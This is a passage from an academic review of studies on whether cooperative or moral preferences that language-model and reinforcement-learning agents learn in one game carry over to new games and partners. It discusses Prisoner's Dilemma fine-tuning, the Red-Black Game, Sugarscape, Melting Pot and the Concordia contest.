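In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues first trained agents on the selfish reward, which taught them to defect, and then continued the training with a moral reward. The agents unlearned the selfish strategy. This matters in practice because a developer may want to correct a model that has learned unwanted behavior from other training.

The reversal is unsurprising given the incentives. Rewarding the agent for joint points instead of its own changes the gain from cooperating from −1 to +2 in every round, whatever its partner does. When two self-interested learners are both defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. But under the utilitarian reward, cooperating against a defector scores 4 instead of 2, so training strengthens cooperation as long as the agent occasionally tries it.

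By the same reasoning, returning to the selfish reward would favour defection again. The retraining shows that the model follows the reward it received most recently in that game. The moves in the training game can't show whether the later cooperation replaced the selfish tendency or only hid it in this kind of prompt.

Training agents on joint rewards can leave them open to exploitation, a weakness that doesn't show up when their partners play tit-for-tat. In the coin-splitting game Trust-and-Split, the cooperative models that Piche and colleagues had trained on the sum of both players' points lost heavily to greedy agents. Because this reward counts a partner's gains in full, an agent has no reason to resist exploitation as long as the total goes up.

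### Training on a preference and testing on unseen games

The closest follow-up, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025), teaches the aim more explicitly. It fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on worked examples instead of rewards. Each example described a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. It then gave the calculation and the best strategy for an agent with a particular preference. Each preference had 400 examples, all with different payoffs, which should have made it harder to succeed by always choosing the same action.

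One preference was purely selfish. The other, called *homo moralis*, gives equal weight to what the agent expects to earn and what it would earn if its partner followed the same strategy. The second part is a version of Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way. *Homo moralis* differs from caring about the partner's points, and Lu and colleagues chose most of the examples so that altruism or a dislike of inequality would have led to a different choice.

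They then tested the agents on the same kind of Prisoner's Dilemma and on two games absent from the training data, the trust game and the ultimatum game. In their version of the ultimatum game, the proposer can offer only an equal split of 100 points or one fixed unequal split, and a refusal leaves both players with 10. All the games were one-shot, in training as well as in the test, so what changed was the game and not the number of rounds. The untrained GPT-4o played all of them too:

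| Choice | Untrained GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained to be moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates as first mover | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates after the partner has | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: sends money | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

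Selfish training changed the second mover in the Prisoner's Dilemma from nearly always repaying cooperation to never repaying it. The trust game presents almost the same choice in a different story. The first player has been generous, and the second knows this but earns more by keeping the money. The selfishly trained agent still returned the money 55% of the time.

Within that 55% average, the agent returned the money more often when keeping it paid more. It returned the money in about a third of cases when keeping it paid 80 points, and in about three quarters when keeping it paid 90. This is strange because a selfish player should never return the money, and a partly selfish one should return it less often when the temptation is larger. So what carried over to the trust game wasn't a preference for more points.

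Results from the ultimatum game are similar. The selfish agent should accept any offer above 10 points, but it refused every offer of 15. The untrained model had accepted about half of those offers, so training the model to maximise its own points made it worse at doing so in this game. Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models without any such training. These came closer to consistent selfishness, almost never cooperating except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game.

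Even in the training game, the selfish agent always cooperated as first mover, although this didn't serve its aim. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, and with the agent's own stated beliefs about how partners respond, cooperating would earn 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that this behavior came from the examples they selected, many of which had cooperation as the best opening move. The utilitarian agent made a similar mistake in Defective Coordination, where it kept choosing an action that had often been right in training but was wrong in that game.

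The moral agent sent and returned money in most trust games, but so did the untrained model, which returned it slightly more often. The agent's high rate of cooperation therefore can't be credited to the training. Better evidence of the training's effect comes from a game where the agent cooperated less. Returning the money gave each player 50 points, while keeping it gave an 80–20 split. Since returning it added nothing to the total, an agent with the trained preference should keep it. The moral agent returned it 30% of the time, down from 86% before training. But when the alternative was a 90–10 split, which also left the total unchanged, it returned the money every time.

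In the ultimatum game, Lu and colleagues' theory predicts that a Kantian player should propose the unequal split, since it is equally likely to be the proposer or the responder, and should accept any offer. The moral agent always proposed the equal split and refused nearly all offers of 15 points. Its pessimistic beliefs about acceptance could explain its proposals under the theory, but not its refusals, which left it with 5 fewer points and its partner with 75 fewer. Someone with an ordinary sense of fairness might play this way, and GPT-4o's proposals were already similar before the training.

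Lu and colleagues summarise each agent by fitting a preference formula to its choices. The weight on the Kantian term was 0.05 for the untrained model and 0.41 for the moral agent, against a target of 0.5. The estimate pools the training game with the two new ones, so it can't show how much of the preference carried over. The 20-character limit on answers may also have hurt the agents' performance, because it was too short for the calculations they had learned to write out.

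A pricing experiment tested the agents in a repeated game, whereas this subject usually concerns transfer out of repeated games. Two sellers set prices over many rounds, and both earn more if both keep prices high. When the instructions hinted at collusion, every agent charged more than the competitive price, and the moral agent raised its prices least. When the instructions stressed competition, the selfish agent charged the competitive price and the moral agent charged well below it.

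Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that moral preferences may make agents more competitive, but the formula used in training implies the reverse. A seller that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more, because high prices are most profitable when both sellers choose them, and the formula gives no weight to customers. The moral agent's low prices may thus reflect a broader idea of decency that GPT-4o already had and that the training brought out. If so, something did transfer to the new game, but it wasn't the preference in the training examples.

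Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, used rewards like those of Tennant and colleagues to train three larger models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, against tit-for-tat. When nobody was trying to manipulate the models, their scores on short moral stories changed little and in no consistent direction.

There is some evidence that generosity in different games depends partly on the same internal activity in a language model, which such training could change. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of activity linked to generosity in the dictator game. Strengthening that pattern while the model was running also raised its contributions in a public goods game and its transfers in a trust game, and weakening it lowered them. The same intervention barely changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so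 it wasn't just raising every number the model gave. But the researchers adjusted the pattern directly, whereas training on a game's moves will change it only if that is the easiest way to earn the reward. A model can usually earn the same reward by learning which action to choose.

Prompts can also carry a preference to new games. *General Social Agents* (2025) used dictator games to tune prompts describing simulated people, guided by an economic theory of how people weigh their own money against others'. It then used the simulated people to predict human choices in new two- and three-player games. Prompts tuned without a theory were less reliable outside the games they were tuned on. These simulated people get their preference from the prompt each time they play, so they don't have to infer it from past rewards.

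*Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) uses a design that would also suit tests of social preferences. It fine-tunes a separate copy of each model on each game, tests every copy on the games it has not seen, and compares the copy's errors with those of the same model before fine-tuning. The models are trained to play equilibrium strategies, in which no player can gain by changing its move alone, so the design has not yet shown whether a model trained to value joint points in one game would pursue them in another.

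## Imitating cooperative arguments, tested in a trading simulation

Training with moral rewards teaches a model which of its moves score well but gives no reasons for them. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to imitate written arguments for cooperating, taken from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between teams. They then tested it in a simulated world where agents trade food to stay alive, which differs from the training game much more than a new payoff table would.

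### The Red-Black Game

In the Red-Black Game, a training exercise from the 1960s, two teams of five play ten rounds. Each round, a team chooses Black, which means cooperating, or Red, which means defecting. It then earns these points:

| | Other team chooses Black | Other team chooses Red |
|---|---|---|
| Team chooses Black | 3 | −6 |
| Team chooses Red | 6 | −3 |

Whatever the other team does, choosing Red adds 3 points to a team's score and takes 9 from the other team's. The payoffs are those of the game Tennant and colleagues used, tripled and then lowered by 6.

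Points are multiplied by three in round 5, by five in round 8 and by ten in round 10. The ten rounds are therefore worth as much as 25 ordinary ones, and the last round accounts for 40% of the points at stake. Two teams that always cooperate earn 150 points between them.

The agents know that the tenth round is the last. Suppose both teams have cooperated for nine rounds and have 45 points each. If the other team cooperates again, a team gets 30 more points by cooperating and 60 by defecting, and nobody can retaliate.

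Before each vote, the five teammates speak in turn, so later speakers can answer earlier ones. They then vote at the same time, and the majority decides.

Hsing and colleagues wrote eight versions of the game with the same incentives. They drew training examples from five, which had stories about climate funding, vaccines, AI safety research, economic relief before an election, and software patches. They kept the other three for testing: a trade war, a dispute over shared GPUs (the chips that run AI models), and a plain version with only colours and points.

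### Training examples without retaliation

The teacher, Kimi-K2, had the highest average joint score of seven models in a preliminary comparison, at 127 out of 150 points. The student, Qwen3-14B, had the lowest, at 25.

Hsing and colleagues simulated 10,000 games against programmed opponents. Some played tit-for-tat or always defected, and one defected only in the three rounds with multiplied points. Kimi-K2 wrote example contributions to the team's discussions. Its instructions were to assess the state of the game, respond to earlier speakers, consider both teams' welfare, keep cooperating even after being exploited, and end with a vote to cooperate.

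The researchers then kept only examples in which the speaker chose cooperation and defended it on principle, whatever the opponent had done. They threw out arguments for retaliating and arguments based only on outcomes. Part of their quality score measured how often a team cooperated right after its rival had defected. Tit-for-tat would score zero on that part because it always defects after a rival defects.

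Qwen3-14B then learned to reproduce the remaining text, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Unlike in reinforcement learning, results affected only which examples were chosen. Half of the quality score used to choose them depended on joint points and on whether the rival became more cooperative. The model learned to copy every chosen example, whether cooperating had gained the team 30 points in the last round or lost it 60.

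So although the training game was repeated, the model did not learn to cooperate by being punished for defecting. Its training examples were closer to unconditional cooperation than to tit-for-tat. Cooperation was the right answer in every example, whereas Lu and colleagues varied the payoffs and the best answer in their written examples.

The filter also left in some appeals to the future. In a sample response from Hsing and colleagues, the speaker warns that defecting would destroy trust with five rounds to go, including the one that counts tenfold, and wants to reciprocate the other team's cooperation. Neither argument applies in a one-shot game. A model that has learned to make these arguments might stop cooperating there, or it might keep making them anyway.

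### New stories and new teammates

On the three versions of the simulation not seen in training, teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of the five with a trained agent raised this to 62.2%, and teams of five trained agents reached 95.6%. Kimi-K2, the trained agents' teacher, had less influence on untrained teammates than a trained agent did, even when prompted to put everyone's welfare first. When given that prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more influence than a trained agent, but without the prompt it had less.

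According to a note in the appendix, the rival team in the main experiments always defected. A team that always cooperates against this rival ends with −150 points and the rival with 150, while a team that always defects leaves both on −75. The trained agents were therefore pushing their teams to give up points to a rival that would never cooperate in return. Concern about retaliation can't explain this, but the agents' training had included an opponent that always defected and the same cooperative response to it.

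The instructions in two of the unseen stories also favoured cooperation. Advisers in the trade war had to maximise the combined economic welfare of both nations, and engineers in the GPU story had to maximise both teams' output. Cooperating always raises the joint total, so an agent that followed its stated goal would cooperate without special training. The surrounding pressure made this hard, at least in the trade war, where the briefing ended by urging the advisers not to be the sucker at the table. The trained agents may have learned to follow the stated goal and ignore the rhetoric. In the plain version, the goal was the "maximum total points", which could mean one team's points or both teams'.

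The size of the effect is uncertain too. In a separate set of five runs per story, adding one trained agent to a team of five raised cooperation only from 32% to 36% in the trade war and from 78% to 80% in the GPU story. Two trained agents raised it to 72% and 88%. These runs can't have used the same conditions as the headline result, because untrained rates of 32% and 78% in two stories would put the average over all three at 37% or more, even if nobody cooperated in the plain version, and the headline result's untrained average is lower than that. In teams of ten and fifteen, the smallest number of trained agents tested brought cooperation to between 98% and 100%.

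Teammates from other model families also became more cooperative. One trained Qwen agent raised cooperation among Llama 3.1 agents from about 65% to 92%. Agents based on Mistral Small 3.1 started at 36% to 46%, depending on the story, and reached 52% to 79%. With three trained agents, both kinds of team cooperated at least 85% of the time, but the trained agents were then a majority and could have won every vote by themselves. These experiments varied the teammates' model but not the trained one, so they don't show whether training another model in the same way would give the same results.

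### Silencing and removing the trained agents

To test whether the arguments mattered, Hsing and colleagues ran games in which the trained agents could say only how they would vote. Reported cooperation fell from 66% to 38% with one trained agent, from 82% to 44% with two, from 89% to 50% with three and from 98% to 50% with four. They conclude that trained agents win over their teammates by persuasion, not just by announcing a vote.

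Three agents who vote Black outvote two who don't, so a team with three silenced agents should cooperate in every round, but the reported rate is oddly only half. Hsing and colleagues also report a joint score of exactly zero for teams with three or four silenced agents. A team that always cooperates against a rival that always defects would produce that score, and averaging the two teams' choices would give a cooperation rate of 50%.

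If the researchers did average the two teams, the silenced agents' own teams cooperated in about 76%, 88%, 100% and 100% of rounds, more often than the teams whose trained agents could argue. The test would then no longer be evidence of persuasion. The joint scores with one and two silenced agents, −31 and −13, also roughly fit this reading. Hsing and colleagues do not describe such averaging, so the test is best treated as unresolved.

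Changes in votes give some support to the idea that trained agents persuaded untrained ones. With one trained agent on the team, untrained agents switched from Red to Black 61 times after the discussion and from Black to Red 28 times. With four trained agents, the counts were 37 and 0. But some of the switches might have happened after any discussion, even one without trained agents.

In another test, once a team was cooperating steadily, the researchers replaced its trained agents with untrained ones. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% when one agent was replaced, and from 100% to 82.5% when three were. Hsing and colleagues take this as a sign that the untrained agents had partly adopted the norm. But the agents could still see the results of earlier play, though not the earlier discussions, and a record of cooperation may be enough to keep a team cooperating.

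Cooperation lasted best in the vaccine and AI safety stories and collapsed most in the plain and election versions. The trained agents may have contributed little to the vaccine result, since untrained Qwen3-14B had earned 138 of 150 points in that story during the preliminary comparison. The AI safety result is more interesting because the untrained model had scored −42 there.

### Trading to survive in Sugarscape

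Sugarscape is a simulated world that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced in 1996. In the version used here, 100 agents move around a 20-by-20 grid for 100 time steps, gathering sugar and spice. Every agent uses some of both at each step and dies if it runs out of either. Half the agents need a lot of sugar and little spice, and the other half need the reverse. An agent's starting supply of the food it uses fastest lasts 11 to 28 steps, so it has to find more or trade for it.

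According to Hsing and colleagues, when two agents meet, they chat, negotiate an exchange and then decide whether to honour the deal. Afterwards they update their beliefs about trust and fairness. They also remember past trades with each partner, and the trading prompt includes that partner's reputation.

The main test compared 100 trained agents with 100 untrained ones. Both populations got the same exploitative prompt, which told them to accumulate as much as possible, drive hard bargains and treat trust as a liability.

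| | Untrained agents | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters ending in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Survival rate (deaths from old age rather than starvation) | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan | 44.3 steps | 72.4 steps |
| Wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

*Alignment Propagation*, an earlier version of this work by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, reports the same trading figures and adds that the trained agents also did better than Gemini 3 Pro given only a prompt.

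These differences are too large to dismiss, and the training data contained nothing about sugar, spice or bartering, so something carried over from the team game. But completing a trade in Sugarscape is a different kind of act from choosing Black.

### Trade as self-interest

An agent with 45 sugar and 8 spice that uses 2 of each per step will run out of spice in four steps. If it swaps 10 sugar for 10 spice, it has enough spice for nine steps and enough sugar for 17. A partner in the opposite position gains just as much. Refusing the swap would be a mistake even for a purely selfish agent.

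The exploitative prompt included an instruction to trade whenever this increased the agent's own holdings, and defined success as the agent's own wealth. By that standard, the trained agents were much better exploiters than the untrained ones, since they died with three times as much wealth. The untrained agents may have failed to trade because they bargained badly or took the warnings about trust too literally.

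Early failures to trade also lead to more failures in this simulation. In an untrained population with a neutral prompt, successful trades fell from 49.7% of encounters in the first 20 steps to 17.9% in steps 61 to 80. Agents that completed few trades came to value cooperation less. A modest advantage in completing the first few trades could therefore grow into a large gap by the end.

Alternatively, training may have weakened the model's response to prompts, so that the trained agents ignored the instruction to exploit. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the neutral population, which had no such instruction, traded in only 34.8% of its encounters. If trained agents had ignored the exploitative prompt and otherwise behaved like untrained ones, their trade rate should have been closer to 35% than to 91.5%.

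A habit of agreeing with people could explain more. The training examples had to engage with earlier speakers, and the one printed in the paper opens by endorsing a colleague's analysis. Two agents that each tend to build on what the other just said will close many deals. Every partner in the main comparison was a copy with the same training, so this habit is hard to separate from concern for others.

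Hsing and colleagues suggest that the training gave the agents a disposition that changes their beliefs. They cite the agents' moral leaning, recorded on a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism), which started at −0.8 in both populations and moved towards altruism by 0.046 in the trained one and 0.002 in the untrained one. The trained agents still described themselves as almost entirely self-interested, which is at least as consistent with skilful trading as with a change in values.

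Adding trained agents to a population mostly did not lead the untrained agents to complete more trades with each other. The researchers mixed trained agents, this time given an altruistic prompt, into populations of neutral, untrained agents. Untrained agents completed 34.8% of their trades with each other when no trained agents were present, 34.5% when trained agents made up a fifth of the population, and 38.2% when they made up half. With half the population trained, the rate rose clearly late in the simulation, to 55.3%. Trained and untrained agents traded successfully with each other in 76% to 83% of encounters, but we can't tell how much of this came from the training because there was no comparison group of untrained agents given the same altruistic prompt.

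### Broken agreements and the last round

The step in Sugarscape closest to a one-shot dilemma comes after two agents agree on a trade. In the example above, an agent that received the spice and kept its sugar would be 10 units richer. Hsing and colleagues describe this step as an embedded Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't report how often agents honoured their agreements, either in their results or in their appendices.

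The trading figures give only a rough upper limit on how often agents broke agreements. If a broken agreement counts as an unsuccessful trade, trained agents broke agreements in at most 8.5% of encounters. The untrained agents' success rate of 21.6% is consistent with agents that cheated constantly, but also with agents that never cheated and rarely reached a deal. It is also unclear how often agents could cheat, because the printed prompts for starting and continuing a trade list four actions (offer, accept, reject and walk away) and state that an agent that accepts sends the goods.

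Even a high rate of honoured agreements wouldn't show whether the agents would cooperate if they expected no future interactions. A cheated partner remembers, and others may learn of it through the agent's reputation, so an agent can benefit from being honest.

The last round of the Red-Black Game, which counts tenfold, removes that incentive, but Hsing and colleagues do not report play in it separately. Several groups of larger teams cooperated in every round, including the last. In the GPU story, however, teams of five with four trained agents cooperated in exactly 90% of rounds in every run, which means one defection per game. If that defection came in round 10, the teams defected when it was safest and most profitable, but it could also have come in round 1 and have nothing to do with the end of the game.

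Last-round cooperation would still be only weak evidence of transfer, because the training examples covered all ten rounds and every one ended with a vote to cooperate. Cooperating in round 10 also adds 60 points to the joint total, which the trade war and GPU instructions told agents to maximise.

### A control for skill and style

Comparing the trained model with the untrained Qwen model shows the overall effect of the training, but not which part of the training caused it. Fine-tuning on almost anything can alter how a model answers. In an example from *InstructReplay* (2026), a model trained on short factual answers was asked to write a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. It wrote a single sentence and ignored the lowercase requirement. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning cut the average length of Qwen3-4B's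 answers on an instruction-following test from 1,721 characters to 572. Hsing and colleagues trained on longer answers, about 300 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), so their model would be more likely to pick up a habit of making reasonable speeches than of answering briefly.

A copy trained on general reasoning problems would show whether any additional training improves trading, but it wouldn't have practised answering teammates. A closer control would keep the teacher, stories, length and courteous tone the same, but have Kimi-K2 argue for Red. If a model trained on those arguments also completed 90% of its trades, the gain would come from practice in discussion rather than from arguments for cooperating.

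Both models would then need a test in which helping the other side costs something. The design of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) could be adapted for this. In its one-shot games, language models publicly announce a move and then choose privately, so researchers can identify every opportunity to break a promise and see who benefits. In Sugarscape, an experimenter could tell an agent that its partner has already delivered the goods, that the two will never meet again and that nobody will learn what the agent does. Adding a harmless instruction, such as to decline every first offer, would check whether the agent still follows its prompt. The explanations then lead to different predictions for an agent with the exploitative prompt:

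| What the training changed | Trade that benefits both | Unobserved chance to keep the partner's goods | Instruction to decline first offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating skill | Accepts | Keeps them without paying | Follows it |
| Less attention to instructions | Acts as it would without the prompt | Acts as it would without the prompt | Often ignores it |
| Disposition to cooperate | Accepts | Pays | Follows it |

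The untrained model should face the same choice under both the exploitative and the neutral prompt. If it already pays its partner under the neutral prompt, a trained agent that pays under the exploitative prompt may only be ignoring its instructions. The trained agent's response to the harmless instruction would help show whether it is.

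## Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar situations

In the main Sugarscape comparison, every trained agent traded with copies of itself. In use, an agent would also meet people and programs that learned their habits elsewhere, and it could do badly with them even if it were inclined to cooperate. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to get past, but they block each other if one learned to pull over to the left and the other to the right. To get past, they need the skill to predict what the other will do and adjust to it.

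Willingness to forgo a gain is different from skill at coordinating. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns fewer points by cooperating than by defecting, however well it predicts its partner. Most tests with new partners measure coordinating skill, so an agent unwilling to give anything up can score well on them.

### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a collection of test environments from the AI lab DeepMind, tests agents with unfamiliar partners in a familiar setting. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, call the setting a substrate, which is a map with its objects, rules and rewards. Developers can train a group of agents on a substrate for as long as they like, then test them there with a background population, a set of players the agents have never met.

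The trained agents are the majority in some tests, where they have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents, and the minority in others, where they have to adapt to the other agents' habits. The score is the average reward of the trained agents alone, rescaled so that an agent acting at random gets roughly 0 and an agent trained on that same test for its own reward gets roughly 1.

One substrate turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a video game for eight players, who walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" items and then zap another player to play a round. How a player plays depends on its mix of items, so a player holding three "cooperate" items and one "defect" item plays as if it cooperated 75% of the time. A session normally lasts 1,000 steps in both training and the test. Only the partners are new in the test, and players can still respond to how others treat them.

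In the published results, which date from 2021 and 2022, agents often scored well with the partners they had trained with and badly with strangers. These agents were small networks trained from scratch, but later work keeps finding the same problem. *Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the Melting Pot collection to over 50 game environments and 250 tests. In it, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn that agents can become "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior" while seeming to make progress. In a cooking game, an agent moving at random did better alongside competent strangers than any trained agent, because it stayed out of their way.

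Both papers also trained "prosocial" agents, which shared their rewards equally during training. In the 2021 stag hunt, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but their test scores were closer to those of random play. Leibo and colleagues attribute the low scores to these agents having learned only to cooperate, since everyone they met in training did the same, which let defectors exploit them.

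On average, the background players earned more with the same prosocial agents than with selfish ones, though not in the cooking and chemistry games, where the prosocial agents had never learned the task properly. So cooperative behaviour did carry over to new partners in some sense. But these agents were rewarded in training for the group's points, as with Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward, so the result is little evidence of whether cooperation learned from the threat of retaliation would carry over too. The main score also leaves out the background players' earnings, so generosity towards them appears in it only as a loss.

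The stag hunt result also did not hold in the 2022 version, which changed the training method and added more tests. In that version, prosocial agents did best in both the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, although selfish agents still scored higher over the whole collection.

Agents can score highly without cooperating. In the 2022 game Coins, the rescaled scores looked excellent because the random agent had done so badly, but no agent had learned to cooperate. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, analysed a later contest in which entries from 23 teams faced 51 tests that the teams had not seen. They estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from its pattern of successes and failures, and found that the leading entries tended to get their high scores on tests that did not require those abilities. Some lower-ranked entries seemed better at cooperating. The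 winner reportedly used hand-written rules tailored to particular substrates, so its success was not a case of learned behaviour transferring.

### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held in late 2024, ran this kind of test in language instead of with figures moving on a grid. Agents say in ordinary sentences what they want to do, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, December 2025) analyzes the results.

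There were five kinds of situation:

- Friends choose a pub together, with different favourites and the risk that one is closed.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike. If enough do, wages rise for everyone, but a worker who stays on the job keeps earning in the meantime.
- Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and have to keep their word.
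- Contestants on a reality show play a series of small games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and talk between rounds.

The 25 teams all used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, without training it. Each team wrote code that specified what the model should remember and consider before acting. They could try their agents on public versions of the five situations and adjust the code. The final test used 14 versions they had not seen, which posed the same kinds of problem but with a different time and place, a different number of players and unfamiliar co-players.

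Smith and colleagues scaled each score from 0, the worst possible result in that scenario, to 1, the best. The average agent scored 0.426. Only five agents did reliably better than a baseline called the rational agent. The top-ranked agent had an Elo rating, a measure of relative strength, of 1588, against the baseline's 1477. On the usual Elo scale, the top-ranked agent would be expected to beat the baseline in about 65% of comparisons.

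Even this lead depended on which agents were playing. When six finalists, including the baseline, played with one another, the agent that had been fourth won, and the former leader came last with 1433, behind the baseline's 1459.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their estimated skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, that is, at enforcing norms.

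These estimates don't cleanly isolate each ability, because there were only five situations. All but haggling are labelled as persuasion, only the pub as coordination, and only the reality show as following conventions. A low score for coordination may therefore come from anything else that makes choosing a pub difficult. The weakness in norm enforcement is somewhat better supported, because both the strike and the reality show have that label. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than in the final test, a sign that they had tuned their code to the public scenarios. The only model used was a small one from 2024, so 0.426 is not a guide to what current models can do.

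The contest's organisers deliberately chose situations in which an agent does well by finding gains for both sides. Defecting could be tempting in the short run, but it typically lowered the agent's own result. A perfectly selfish agent with excellent social skills should therefore do very well. Some tests included uncooperative co-players, but there the agent's task was to avoid being exploited. A good result would mean that an agent can recognise an opportunity for mutual gain among strangers, but we still wouldn't know what it does when it could gain more by letting them down.

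### Variety in partners and variety in places

Agents that have adapted only to each other might do better with strangers if they trained with more varied partners. Weis and colleagues found that such variety can even produce cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues asked whether training with varied partners also prepares agents for unfamiliar environments.

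The first experiment used a simple foraging game on a grid with two goals, where two agents are rewarded only if both go to the same goal and stay there. Some agents trained with many partners but with the goals always in the same positions, while others trained with the goals in many positions but only with copies of themselves. Both groups did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions.

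Agents trained only with varied partners failed when the goals moved. Agents trained only with varied goals coped with new goal positions but did worse with a new partner. When the partner and the positions were both new, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained on both kinds of variety.

The reason seems to be that even agents trained in many places settle on private conventions. Zhang and colleagues found an example in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. When a cook stood below a pot, holding an onion and facing left, some of their agents usually moved left and others turned to the pot. Either choice works with a partner that expects it, but an agent that has only played with itself never learns that there is another way.

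As a remedy, they first train a population of agents separately, each in self-play across many kitchens, and keep early, middle and late versions of each so that partners differ in skill as well as habits. They then train a new agent with this frozen population, again across many kitchens, while it also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later. This requires the agent to anticipate its partner, and performance dropped when the researchers removed the prediction task.

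In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, the resulting agent earned more with human partners than five alternatives did, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in those kitchens, although four of the alternatives had.

These results concern only skill, because the two players always receive the same reward and neither can gain by defecting. Suppose an agent counts each of its partner's points as worth *k* of its own, as in the first section. If both receive *R* points, the outcome is worth (1 + *k*)*R* to the agent, so the best action is the same whether the agent is selfish, with a *k* of zero, or very generous. Results from these games therefore cannot be used to determine whether training produced a selfish agent or a generous one.

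Language models can have the same trouble with unfamiliar partners. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play a stag hunt, where everyone gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag, and a player who hunts a hare gets a safe 3. Groups of four different models never cooperated, while groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, cooperated 52.2% of the time. When the groups of four different models could exchange a single word before each round, they cooperated 48.3% of the time. A player cannot gain by deserting a successful stag hunt, so their failure to cooperate without communication looks like a lack of trust or of a shared expectation rather than greed.

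### Experience kept in the prompt

A language model can also carry experience from one game to the next without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) if its prompt includes a record of earlier play.

Showing models more of a game's history can make them less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of a model played up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and could see between 0 and 80 of the previous rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. Much of the lost cooperation returned when the researchers replaced the history with an invented one of the same length that was full of cooperation, which suggests that the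 content of the history mattered as well as its length.

The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-run consequences in a public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, three of which were not in the training data. They had selected the examples for their reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to look ahead. It is unlikely to have just learned to choose one label, because the action names differed between games. But every game had a 99% chance of another round and a copy of the model as the partner, so the model never faced a one-shot game or a different partner.

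In those games, agents played against the same partner they remembered. Hishiki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, let agents based on Google's Gemini move around a two-dimensional space and play Prisoner's Dilemmas with whoever was nearby. Agents with longer memories interpreted those memories more negatively. With long memory, cooperation collapsed among agents assigned varied personalities but mostly survived among agents assigned none, apparently because Gemini was inclined to cooperate from the start.

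That inclination can easily be mistaken for transfer. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), small open models with no special training for the game played 100 rounds after being told that their opponent would keep changing. Several of them cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people in a comparable experiment.

### First moves with a new partner

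The tournament between language models mentioned earlier looked more directly at what happens when a partner is new. It tested repeated play and group competition separately and together, as Efferson and colleagues' evolutionary model had. Two teams of three agents played Prisoner's Dilemmas, and an agent could leave a match and go on to the next opponent. The researchers recorded how often agents cooperated in the first round of a match, before they knew anything about their opponent, including which team it belonged to:

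| Model | Repeated play only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Combining repeated play with group competition raised first-round cooperation by 12 to 14 percentage points in Qwen3 and Phi-4, but not in Cogito, which cooperated most under group competition alone. The effect on Phi-4 was larger over all rounds, where its cooperation rate was 21% with repeated play, 13% with group competition, and 43% with both. Cogito was also the worst of the three at answering questions about the rules and the state of the game, so its high cooperation rates may reflect a general tendency to cooperate more than strategy.

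The gains for Qwen3 and Phi-4 are modest. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly with those for repeated play alone (for Qwen3, 31% to 47% against 20% to 34%), and the intervals are probably too narrow because the same few agents played many matches.

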